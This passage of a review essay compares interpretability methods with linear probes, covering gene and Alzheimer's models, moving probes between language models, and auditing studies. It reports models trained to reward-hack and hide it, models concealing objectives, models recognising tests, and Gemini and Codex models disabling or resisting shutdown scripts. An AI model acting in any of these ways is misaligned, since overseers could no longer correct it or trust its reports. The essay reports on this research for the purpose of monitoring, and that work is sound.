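where each row of G describes a gene whose activity is measured, each row of P describes a gene that the researchers changed, W is fitted to the training data, and b is each gene's average level over the training experiments. No deep-learning model consistently beat this baseline, or even b alone.

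Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then replaced G with the gene embeddings from scGPT. The linear model did as well as scGPT's own output layers or better, so a generic readout was enough to extract what scGPT had learned about the task. But it did not consistently beat a linear model whose G and P came only from the training data. The best results came from a P learned from gene-silencing experiments in another cell type. The models mostly lacked training on interventions, which a better readout would not have supplied. All the tests used laboratory cell lines, so the models may do better on other cells.

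ESM2 starts from a stronger position because it has already learned a good deal from natural proteins about which changes a protein can tolerate. An SAE can reorganise that knowledge, and there is room for improvement when measurements are scarce. The algorithm extracted from scGPT was also used to identify cell types, a more suitable target than gene regulation, because genes that are active together help identify a cell's type whether or not one controls the other.

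A model can also learn something relevant and still have no practical use. Geneformer's attention predicted the effects of silencing a gene much better than chance, but a simple measure of each gene's variability already captured the useful part of that signal. Kendiukhov recommends testing such simple scores, and checking whether the new tool adds anything to them, before claiming to have found gene regulation. These checks take far less work than tracing a circuit.

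### A simple feature found inside an Alzheimer's model

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers looked inside Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model built by the company Prima Mente, to find a simple input feature. Pleiades was trained on human DNA and methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood, and Prima Mente had trained a classifier on Pleiades' embeddings of these fragments to detect Alzheimer's disease. The classifier's training data came from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had the disease.

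Goodfire first used ordinary probes, which could read both a fragment's methylation and its length from the last layer. It then trained an SAE on that layer and used gradients to estimate which features the classifier relied on. Nine features, all strongly correlated with fragment length, accounted for most of the classifier's performance. This was unexpected because earlier work on Alzheimer's had concentrated on methylation, although cancer researchers already used fragment lengths for early detection.

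The team then built a logistic regression that doesn't need Pleiades at all. They computed seven measures of fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate inputs. They repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the training group and kept the 11 inputs chosen at least 90 times. They applied the same procedure to methylation and to estimates of which cells the fragments came from, and tested everything on 25 people from another study, called OPTIMA:

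| Inputs to the classifier | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

These are Goodfire's own figures. With 25 people, the intervals overlap widely, so fragment length's lead over methylation could easily shrink in a larger group. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests it doesn't simply detect any brain disease. But fragment length can also depend on how a laboratory collects and processes blood. The team ranked the regions within each person to reduce such effects, but acknowledges that it can't yet tell whether the signal comes from the disease or from a confounder.

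The comparison doesn't show that the simple classifier is more accurate than generic probing, because it included other biological measurements but no probe on Pleiades' embeddings. The classifier's advantage is that a laboratory can calculate fragment lengths directly from sequencing data, without running a 7-billion-parameter model.

How much the interpretability work contributed is harder to judge, because a researcher who knew the cancer literature could have tried fragment length without any model and built the same classifier. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model. In its full account, it makes the more modest claim that looking inside the model helped the team decide which of many possible signals to test first. The probes alone would not have settled which to test first, because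 they found methylation as well as length. To test whether looking inside the model helped, researchers could compare the nine features with those chosen by a simpler method, such as running the same selection procedure on every known type of measurement and keeping whichever does best in cross-validation on the 81 training patients.

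## Can such tools be moved to new models?

Companies replace and retrain their language models often, and a probe's weights refer to the coordinates of one particular model. Suppose the hotel chain's model has activations of only two numbers. A complaint gives (1, 0) and an ordinary message gives (−1, 0), so a probe with w = (1, 0) scores them 1 and −1. The model computes its own output score with the weights u = (2, 1), which give 2 and −2. Now rotate every activation, and u as well, by 90 degrees:

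(a, b) → (−b, a)

The complaint moves to (0, 1), the ordinary message to (0, −1), and u to (−1, 2). The output scores are still 2 and −2, so the model behaves as before, but the old probe now scores both messages 0.

Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two models have final-layer activations of the same dimension and give identical output scores for every input, then under standard conditions an invertible matrix A relates their final activations, h and h′, by h′ = A h. A probe w on the first model then becomes w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀ w on the second. Separately trained models don't behave identically, and most probes use earlier layers, so only experiments can show whether a linear map relates two real models.

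### Ways to move a tool

| Method | Data | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the probe | Labelled examples | One run of the new model per example, then a small regression |
| Map the new model's activations to the old one's | Unlabelled texts | Runs of both models, then a large regression |
| Describe each input by its distance to shared examples | A few hundred unlabelled examples | One run of each model per example, then a comparison with all of them for every new input |
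| Carry an SAE through a map | The same as for the map | The same as for the map, and usually more SAE training |
| Export a component | None from the new model | The analysis that finds the component |

A map adds nothing to the cost of running the probe. If T and t convert the new model's activation h′ into the old coordinates, then

w·(T h′ + t) + b = (Tᵀw)·h′ + (w·t + b)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the new model. The same substitution works for an SAE's encoder, and a second map in the opposite direction converts its decoder. An exported tool such as the one from scGPT doesn't need to be moved because it runs without a host model, but it also doesn't improve when a better model appears.

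### Moving probes, features and steering directions through a map

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fitted such maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. It moved a linear probe from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, where the probe's average accuracy across eight datasets was similar to that of a probe trained on the larger model.

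A map between models can transfer a probe well and still lose a lot of other information. When the team ran the first layers of Gemma-2-2B, mapped the resulting activations into Gemma-2-9B and ran the larger model's remaining layers, the prediction loss was 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the larger model alone. Mapping from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium raised the loss less, from 2.77 to 3.08.

SAEs transferred less well than probes. A transferred SAE can only use as many independent directions as the smaller model has, and it reconstructed the larger model's activations much worse than an SAE trained on that model. It was more useful as a starting point for further training, which on the Pythia pair reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% fewer operations than training from scratch. That count includes fitting the map between the models but not training the smaller model's SAE. For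 small SAEs, fitting the map took more operations than it saved.

Lee and Kondor tested probes across families. They trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B and moved them with unlabelled texts only. For the five main concepts, the AUROCs were:

| Concept | Original on Qwen-7B | Moved to Qwen-3B | Moved to Qwen-14B | Moved to Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.926 |
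| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.669 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.773 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.972 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.820 |

Most of the probes kept nearly all of their accuracy, but the jailbreak probe became almost useless on Mistral. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also reports lower accuracy for probes moved through a linear map, though accuracy fell less when both models were from the DeepSeek family.

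Lee and Kondor's method aligns only the directions that at least one of the probes uses. A full map did much better on concepts outside the probe set. On Mistral, for example, it scored 0.929 for privacy violations, compared with 0.677 for their restricted map. Lee and Kondor count the lower score as an advantage, because an engineer without labels has no other sign that the probe set doesn't cover a concept. But the "silent failures" that they say the restricted map prevents include many monitors that would have worked.

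The results for steering are more uneven. Chen and colleagues took directions that make Gemma-2 answer in another language and moved them between the 2B and 9B models, which worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that such maps exist because models trained on similar data share a set of basic features. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, used maps fitted on harmless inputs to move steering directions from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to models with 14 to 70 billion. The moved directions had no consistent advantage over directions estimated in the larger model.

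### Shared examples instead of a map

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map. They choose 300 to 600 example texts, called anchors, and describe every input by its angle to each anchor aᵢ:

rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

Here g(x) joins the activations from all layers into one long vector. In the two-number example, the 90-degree rotation changes every activation but none of the angles between them, so a probe trained on angles would still work. A general invertible matrix can also stretch the space, which changes the angles, so the method assumes real models differ by something close to a rotation.

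The table shows AUROCs averaged over a pool of six models, or four for mathematics. The moved probe is the candidate that transferred best among the other models in the pool, so choosing it requires labels for several models.

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchor probe, same model | Anchor probe, moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Right answer, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
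| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Maths solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Bakker and Louizos summarise this as keeping at least 85% of the AUROC above chance. That is true of averages over groups of tasks, but the probes kept only about 81% on BeaverTails and 59% on TruthfulQA. Losses were also larger when Bakker and Louizos measured how many cases the probes caught at a 10% false-alarm rate, which is closer to how a monitor is used.

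In a control experiment, ordinary probes moved directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and the same activation size.

The best transfer result came from a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which scored 0.948 on the 70-billion version, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. The worst result came from the mathematics probe, which scored 0.524 when moved to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.785, so the model does contain the information, but not in the place the moved probe reads.

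### Probes on a fine-tuned host

A fine-tuned model starts from the old model's coordinates, so the old probe may still work without any map. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety-related labels on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested them unchanged after different updates to the models. After quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of the tests. It fell that much in 43% of the tests after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the weights, and in 54% after LoRA on a quantized model.

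The losses depended heavily on the label. Across all updates, probes for personal information had such a drop in 57% of tests. The figure was 8% for probes that separate requests a model should refuse from harmless requests that resemble them.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes lost almost no performance when the model underwent heavier training. He trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027, although the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees.

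Such a turn should reduce the probe's performance only modestly. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, a turn of θ multiplies the distance between them along the probe's direction by cos θ. A 30-degree turn leaves 87% of that distance, which would lower an AUROC of 0.92 to about 0.89. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than the formula predicts, perhaps because part of the turn was in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

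The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, the same prompts Duan used for his most stable label. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan averaged over six fixed layers. Neither result supports a general rule that probes survive fine-tuning.

A probe's scores can also shift while its AUROC stays stable. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models, and 38 to 68% on the reasoning models. An engineer who reuses the probe would therefore still have to reset its threshold.

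Damaged probes were easy to repair. Duan used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the fine-tuned model's activations back to the original ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though recovering half the lost AUROC counted as a repair. The probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original level. Retraining with labels recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information without erasing it.

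An SAE can also keep working after its model is fine-tuned. Tsatsos cites work in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat version. The same approach failed on the first Gemma 2B model.

### Do mechanisms carry over better than directions?

If two models solve a task with the same mechanism, an analysis of one might serve for both. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to check this without working out what the mechanism is. They create altered versions of each model by changing components that don't matter for the task. They then take one version of model 1 and check whether its activations are closer to those of another version of model 1 or to those of a version of model 2. They repeat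 this n times with each model in the leading role and count how often the model's own version is at least as close, which gives s:

score = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two models are indistinguishable, a model's own version wins half the time, so s = n and the score is 1. If its own version always wins, s = 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on 600 small transformers, each built to use one of six known procedures to check whether ten numbers include each number from 1 to 10 once. Pairs of models that used the same procedure scored high. Pairs that sorted the numbers in different ways averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting model and one counting model averaged 0.01.

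The next test used a task in which the model reads, for example, "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the key to" and should continue with "Anna". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models solve this task with one circuit and Pythia models with another. The similarity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B appeared equivalent, so researchers could analyze the smaller model instead of the larger one.

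GPT-2 and Pythia show that models can do the same task with different mechanisms, in which case a tool built on one model's circuit has no counterpart in the other. The check also requires knowing the circuit in both models, since the circuits determine which components may be altered. Sun and Toneva used circuits that others had already published. The check measures closeness by how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other, so a high score suggests that a probe could move between the models too, and is no reason to think that mechanisms are more portable than directions.

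*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) tests transfer to new tasks rather than new models. Bektursun froze six layers of Gemma 4 31B, which he describes as trained only on text, and trained a small interface with 113,000 parameters to feed them strings of bits. On a memory task, the error was 0.05. A transformer with 6.4 million parameters trained from scratch had an error of 0.44, barely better than guessing. In a simulated robot task with a larger interface, a single frozen layer succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 1% for the same layer with random weights. However, one of the three training runs failed completely, and an existing method succeeds 74% of the time.

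In one robot run, switching off a head that copies words in English text cut success from 63% to 10%, while switching off a comparison head cut it to 47%. The difference was smaller over five runs, where the loss from switching off the copying head was on average 1.8 times the loss from switching off the comparison head. But the four heads that Bektursun singled out could not do any of the tasks alone. He reused whole layers with hundreds of millions of parameters or more, which are far from a small portable tool.

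### The price of refitting

The hotel chain can reuse its labelled messages with every new model, because a label such as "complaint" describes only the message. Google's Gemini probes needed about 3,000 examples. If each example has 200 tokens and the new model has 70 billion parameters, collecting the activations takes about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, at two operations per parameter for each token. This takes roughly seven minutes at 200 trillion operations per second. Fitting a linear probe adds very little time.

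Fitting a map between two models' activations usually takes more work than training a new probe. If both models have 4,096-number activations, the map has about 16.8 million entries, compared with 4,097 parameters for the probe, and fitting it requires running both models. The map is worth fitting mainly when many probes will share it.

Portability matters more when labels are expensive or private, or when they describe the model's own behaviour, such as whether its answers are right. Labels of this last kind have to be collected again for each model. Lee and Kondor report that for toxicity and sentiment, probes moved without any labels did as well as probes trained on 500 labelled examples from the new model.

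But an engineer needs some labels anyway, to choose a threshold and to check whether the moved probe works. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), which tests 42 pairs of models, uses labelled validation data in one setting to choose which layer's probe to apply after the mapping. A hundred labelled examples, half of them positive, would be enough to distinguish a score of 0.52 from 0.78, and so to detect the failure on GPT-OSS. The engineer could then add those examples to the training data for a new probe.

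## Is beating a probe the right test of interpretability?

Most comparisons between interpretability tools and probes start with labelled examples, which is where probes are strongest. A probe can't find a concept nobody thought to label. It also can't explain why a model made a mistake or show which part of the model to change. Suppose the hotel chain's chatbot has started steering guests towards the most expensive rooms. Engineers who don't suspect this have no reason to label examples, so they won't train a probe to detect it.

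On this view, comparing interpretability with probes tests it on a task for which a good tool already existed. Marks argues that a probe used purely as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability. But discovery and repair also have simple baselines, such as searching the training data, questioning the model or deleting words from the input, and one of these may outperform even a tool that no probe can replace.

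### Removing a misleading cue

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on activations from the small model Pythia-70M to tell nurses from professors by their biographies. All the nurses in the training set were women and all the professors were men. On a balanced test set, the classifier was right only 63% of the time because it had largely learned to detect gender.

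A second probe can't isolate the gender cue here, because a probe for "woman" would have the same positive and negative examples as a probe for "nurse" and would end up with the same weights. The researchers' method, SHIFT, instead estimates which SAE features affect the classifier most, and a person then inspects each one and marks those that concern gender. Zeroing the marked features and retraining the classifier on the same biased data raised its accuracy to 93%, as high as training on balanced data.

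A later critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, found that the task was easier than it looked:

| Method | Accuracy on balanced data | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, all 55 features, no retraining | 88.5% | 76% |
| Only the 10 features of the input vectors | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 4 | 86.5% | not reported |
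| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The worst group is the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier is least accurate. Ten of the 55 features describe the token vectors before any layer has run, so each can respond to little more than a single word such as "she". Removing these ten worked better than removing the other 45, so much of SHIFT's effect came from ignoring particular words. An engineer can get that effect by deleting pronouns and titles from the training texts and then fitting an ordinary probe.

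But the 93.7% for this simple method comes from layer 1. On layer 4, which SHIFT used, deleting words did slightly worse than SHIFT without retraining. An engineer with only biased data would also have no accuracy figures showing that layer 1 was better.

Marks says the word-deletion result makes him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems. He still thinks the underlying argument holds, because some cues can't be removed by deleting words. For example, a model might answer with what it believes or with what it expects the user to believe, and the two answers may agree in all the available data. He attributes most of interpretability's value to cases like this, and only about 35% to finding problems nobody anticipated. One respondent doubted that such cases would arise often, since researchers could spend the same effort building data that separates the two. The critique mentions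 promising results for similar methods on more complex datasets, but identifies no attempt to separate a pair that matters for safety, such as flattery and correctness.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Marks and other researchers, mostly at Anthropic, ran an auditing game in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model to find its objective, and three succeeded. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data.

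SAE features could expose the objective, but so could semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. No probe could have competed in this game, but semantic search did well without using the model's internals. Marks concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, points out that a small share of the training documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search for them. Searching the training documents could fail if a model had acquired an objective that none of them describes.

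*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. The researchers trained each model on either chats that demonstrate its behaviour or documents that describe it, then trained it, weakly or strongly, not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool, but couldn't search the training data. It made ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

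| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the chat, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the generated prompts, a second language model wrote many varied inputs and the agent received all the answers. None of the three best tools reads activations.

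The five tools that use the model's internals helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The average success rate on these models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of the five, steering towards honesty, lowered that average because it made models admit to faults they didn't have. By the paper's figures, the other four must have averaged about 51%, still far below the 86.6% for continuing plain text. On models with the stronger training, using internals lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

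Continuing plain text probably works so well on these models because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour will write similar ones. Like semantic search, this method reveals training data. On models trained on chats and given the stronger training, no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 points.

SAE features led to some discoveries. On the easiest model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with SAE features, compared with 1 by chatting and 15 by continuing plain text. In another case, the features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue that the model was faking solutions to pass tests, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect such gaps to narrow as agents improve, so a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might use the same tool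 better.

### Finding patterns in text

An SAE can also help find patterns in data rather than in a model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called HypotheSAEs for questions such as why some headlines get more clicks than others. The method trains an SAE on embeddings of the texts, selects the features that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe each one, for example as "mentions being surprised or shocked". Researchers can then test each description as a hypothesis on new headlines.

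HypotheSAEs needs a label for the outcome, but users don't have to guess in advance which concepts might explain it. A probe on the same embeddings could predict clicks without suggesting a reason, so the relevant comparison is with other methods of generating hypotheses, several of which prompt a language model with examples. On synthetic data with known patterns, HypotheSAEs beat them by at least 0.06 in F1. On real data, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings and used a tenth to a hundredth of the compute of recent methods based on language models. A significant feature may still only correlate with what makes people click, so a newspaper would have to test new headlines to find out whether it causes clicks.

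This is better evidence for SAEs than most of the auditing results, because the baselines had the same data and task. It also fits Google DeepMind's advice to use SAEs for discovery but build a labelled dataset once there is a clear concept to study.

### Does locating a fact help to change it?

If researchers know where a model stores a fact, they should be able to correct or remove it there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using a method called causal tracing. It adds noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model can no longer complete a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". It then restores the original activation at one layer and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns:

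tracing effect = p(Paris, one layer restored) − p(Paris, noise only)

A large tracing effect suggests that the layer matters for recalling the fact. The researchers then edited the weights of different layers to change the fact, and found almost no relationship between an edit's success and the tracing effect at the same layer. Editing often worked well at layers where the tracing effect was small, and knowing the layer at which edits usually succeed predicted success much better than tracing each fact did.

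This can happen because every layer adds to the same residual stream. An edited layer can push the output toward "Rome" strongly enough to outweigh a push toward "Paris" from elsewhere in the model. The edit then succeeds even though the model may still store the old fact.

That possibility matters more when the aim is to remove knowledge permanently. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues compared tracing-style methods with an analysis of how the model recalls facts. They identified the MLP layers that look up a subject's attributes, such as an athlete's sport, and restricted the edits to those layers. These edits held up better than the alternatives when the researchers rephrased the question or tried to retrain the model on the removed facts, and had fewer side effects.

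The two studies are compatible. Finding which components affect the answer is little help in choosing where to edit, but finding and editing the components that perform the lookup can make the edit harder to reverse. Checking only whether the model gives the new answer would not have revealed this advantage. Not every kind of analysis has this benefit, since Google DeepMind reports that SAEs did poorly at unlearning.

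### Tools that put activations into words

Some newer tools describe an activation in ordinary language, so the user doesn't need labels or a list of features. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is the writer unhappy?" The researchers insert the activations at the placeholders, scaled to match the size of the oracle's own activations. They train the oracle on questions whose answers they know from the text that produced the activations. In AuditBench, such oracles were one of the two best tools that use a model's internals.

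A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns without such questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together at Anthropic. One writes a description of an activation h, and the other uses only the description to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training reduces the angle between the two vectors:

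loss = 1 − (h·ĥ) / (‖h‖ ‖ĥ‖)

Agents with NLAs outperformed the baselines on an automated auditing benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed without the model's training data. This result is the most direct answer so far to the objection that auditing amounts to semantic search, although it comes from the team that developed NLAs.

However, the descriptions can be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the first model may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a paper on methods for analysing features, notes that the rate of verifiably false claims about the input doesn't fall with training.

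This can happen because the loss can be very small when only one detail is wrong. Suppose a description of the wrong message turns the reconstruction 60 degrees away from h, while one wrong detail in an otherwise perfect description turns it by 10 degrees. The loss is 0.5 in the first case and 0.015 in the second. Training therefore does little to prevent a description that reports a dirty bathroom when the guest complained about a dirty bedroom.

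Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this difference on one publicly released NLA, scoring each description by how closely the NLA's second model could reconstruct the true activation from it. Across 40 conversations, the right description scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against a fluent alternative that differed in one false claim, it scored higher only 60.2% of the time, which isn't clearly better than guessing given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points.

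A human monitor would probably do worse, because the judge, unlike a human, could compare each description with the true activation. Rewording the descriptions made little difference, so the two models don't seem to rely on a private code. The experiment assumes the NLA's own description is true, which may not always be the case. The false claims were also only about the content of the conversation, which a monitor could check by reading it. The experiment didn't test claims about the model's plans, where an NLA would be most useful.

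Further training may reduce the problem. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a method that first turns an activation into text without access to the question, and uses preference training to make the text more accurate. Denamganaï suggests adding a penalty to NLA training that applies when a false description scores as well as the true one.

### The case for proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now recommends judging research by proxy tasks, which researchers can carry out on current models as stand-ins for a goal involving future ones. It also recommends starting with simple methods, including prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing more complex methods only when these fail.

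The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They only partly understood the model, and the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better. Subtracting the direction might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, for instance if the direction included concepts related to misalignment. The DeepMind team doubts this but considers it important to check.

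In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The team read the model's reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team stopped there, without studying any activations. The explanation may not apply to other models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction.

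The team says it spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with few active features, but couldn't tell what a better score meant for practical use. It says it learned more from testing SAE probes on practical tasks.

A proxy task can still measure understanding. Someone who claims to know why a model deceives users could predict the smallest change to a prompt that would stop the deception, then test that change. The team's position therefore requires a result that could show the researcher is wrong and a comparison with whatever simple method could do the same job, but it doesn't require every interpretability tool to beat a probe.

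### What proxy tasks may miss

One criticism is that researchers can get better at a proxy without getting closer to the goal. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark but miss real deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy and the goal might diverge, but critics object that the team doesn't explain how researchers would notice.

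If AuditBench had included only its easiest models, tools based on model internals would have looked generally useful. Results on the harder models showed that they were not. Varying the task can expose this kind of error, at least when researchers know what to vary. But nobody knows which of AuditBench's 56 models, if any, resembles a future model with a real hidden objective.

Critics also fear that researchers will pursue metrics instead of understanding. If research on internals has to beat methods that take fewer resources, the projects that survive will be those that raised a score, whether or not they explained anything. NLAs, for example, help agents in an audit, although nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which claim. But Denamganaï used another metric to find the weakness in the NLAs' descriptions. His experiment is a reason to choose metrics that depend on understanding,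 rather than to give up metrics.

The most general objection is that nobody can predict the payoff of basic science. A critic in the discussion of Google DeepMind's paper asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before developing them. On this view, demanding results within ten years steers people away from the most important questions. Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

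The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, though its members disagree about how much of it there should be. They want some researchers to continue with it but think it attracts too many. They advise exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for a task that could confirm the findings. Researchers with good ideas may decide to keep exploring at that point, but this option gives only weak protection to a theory that needs years before it predicts anything.

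### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues for trying to understand networks completely. He compares simple methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. A debugger, which shows the program's whole state, can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models. A fix that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning, but someone who understands why it works has a better idea of which changes would break it.

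Gao, who works at OpenAI but gives his personal view, doesn't reject measurement. One of his tests replaces a model's activations with values predicted from the explanations of its features, and checks whether the model still performs well. Another disables everything outside a proposed circuit. He says researchers have to use weaker tests for now because every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest ones they can devise.

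Researchers have made progress in finding smaller circuits. The circuit found in 2022 for choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Anna and Ben has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But the team trained new, sparse models to do this, and Gao only expects that the approach will extend to existing models.

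A critic of Gao's essay objects that no person could keep every detail of a large model in mind. Even a complete answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. If researchers settle for a reasonable argument instead, their work closely resembles pragmatic interpretability. A supporter argues that the pragmatic approach is limited because training a model to satisfy a monitor also gives it an incentive to hide what the monitor looks for. Deeper understanding might be harder to evade and could help developers fix the cause, but neither side cites an experiment that compares the two approaches on these points.

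*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a compromise in which an AI assistant interprets a model for people. Developers train the assistant to predict the model's behaviour from its activations. One part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another part answers a user's questions from that list alone. Developers can measure how well the assistant predicts behaviour, and people can inspect the list. But as with an NLA, accurate predictions don't guarantee that the stated concepts are true. The paper suggests rewarding the assistant for claims that people can test, or for answers that help them perform better on a task.
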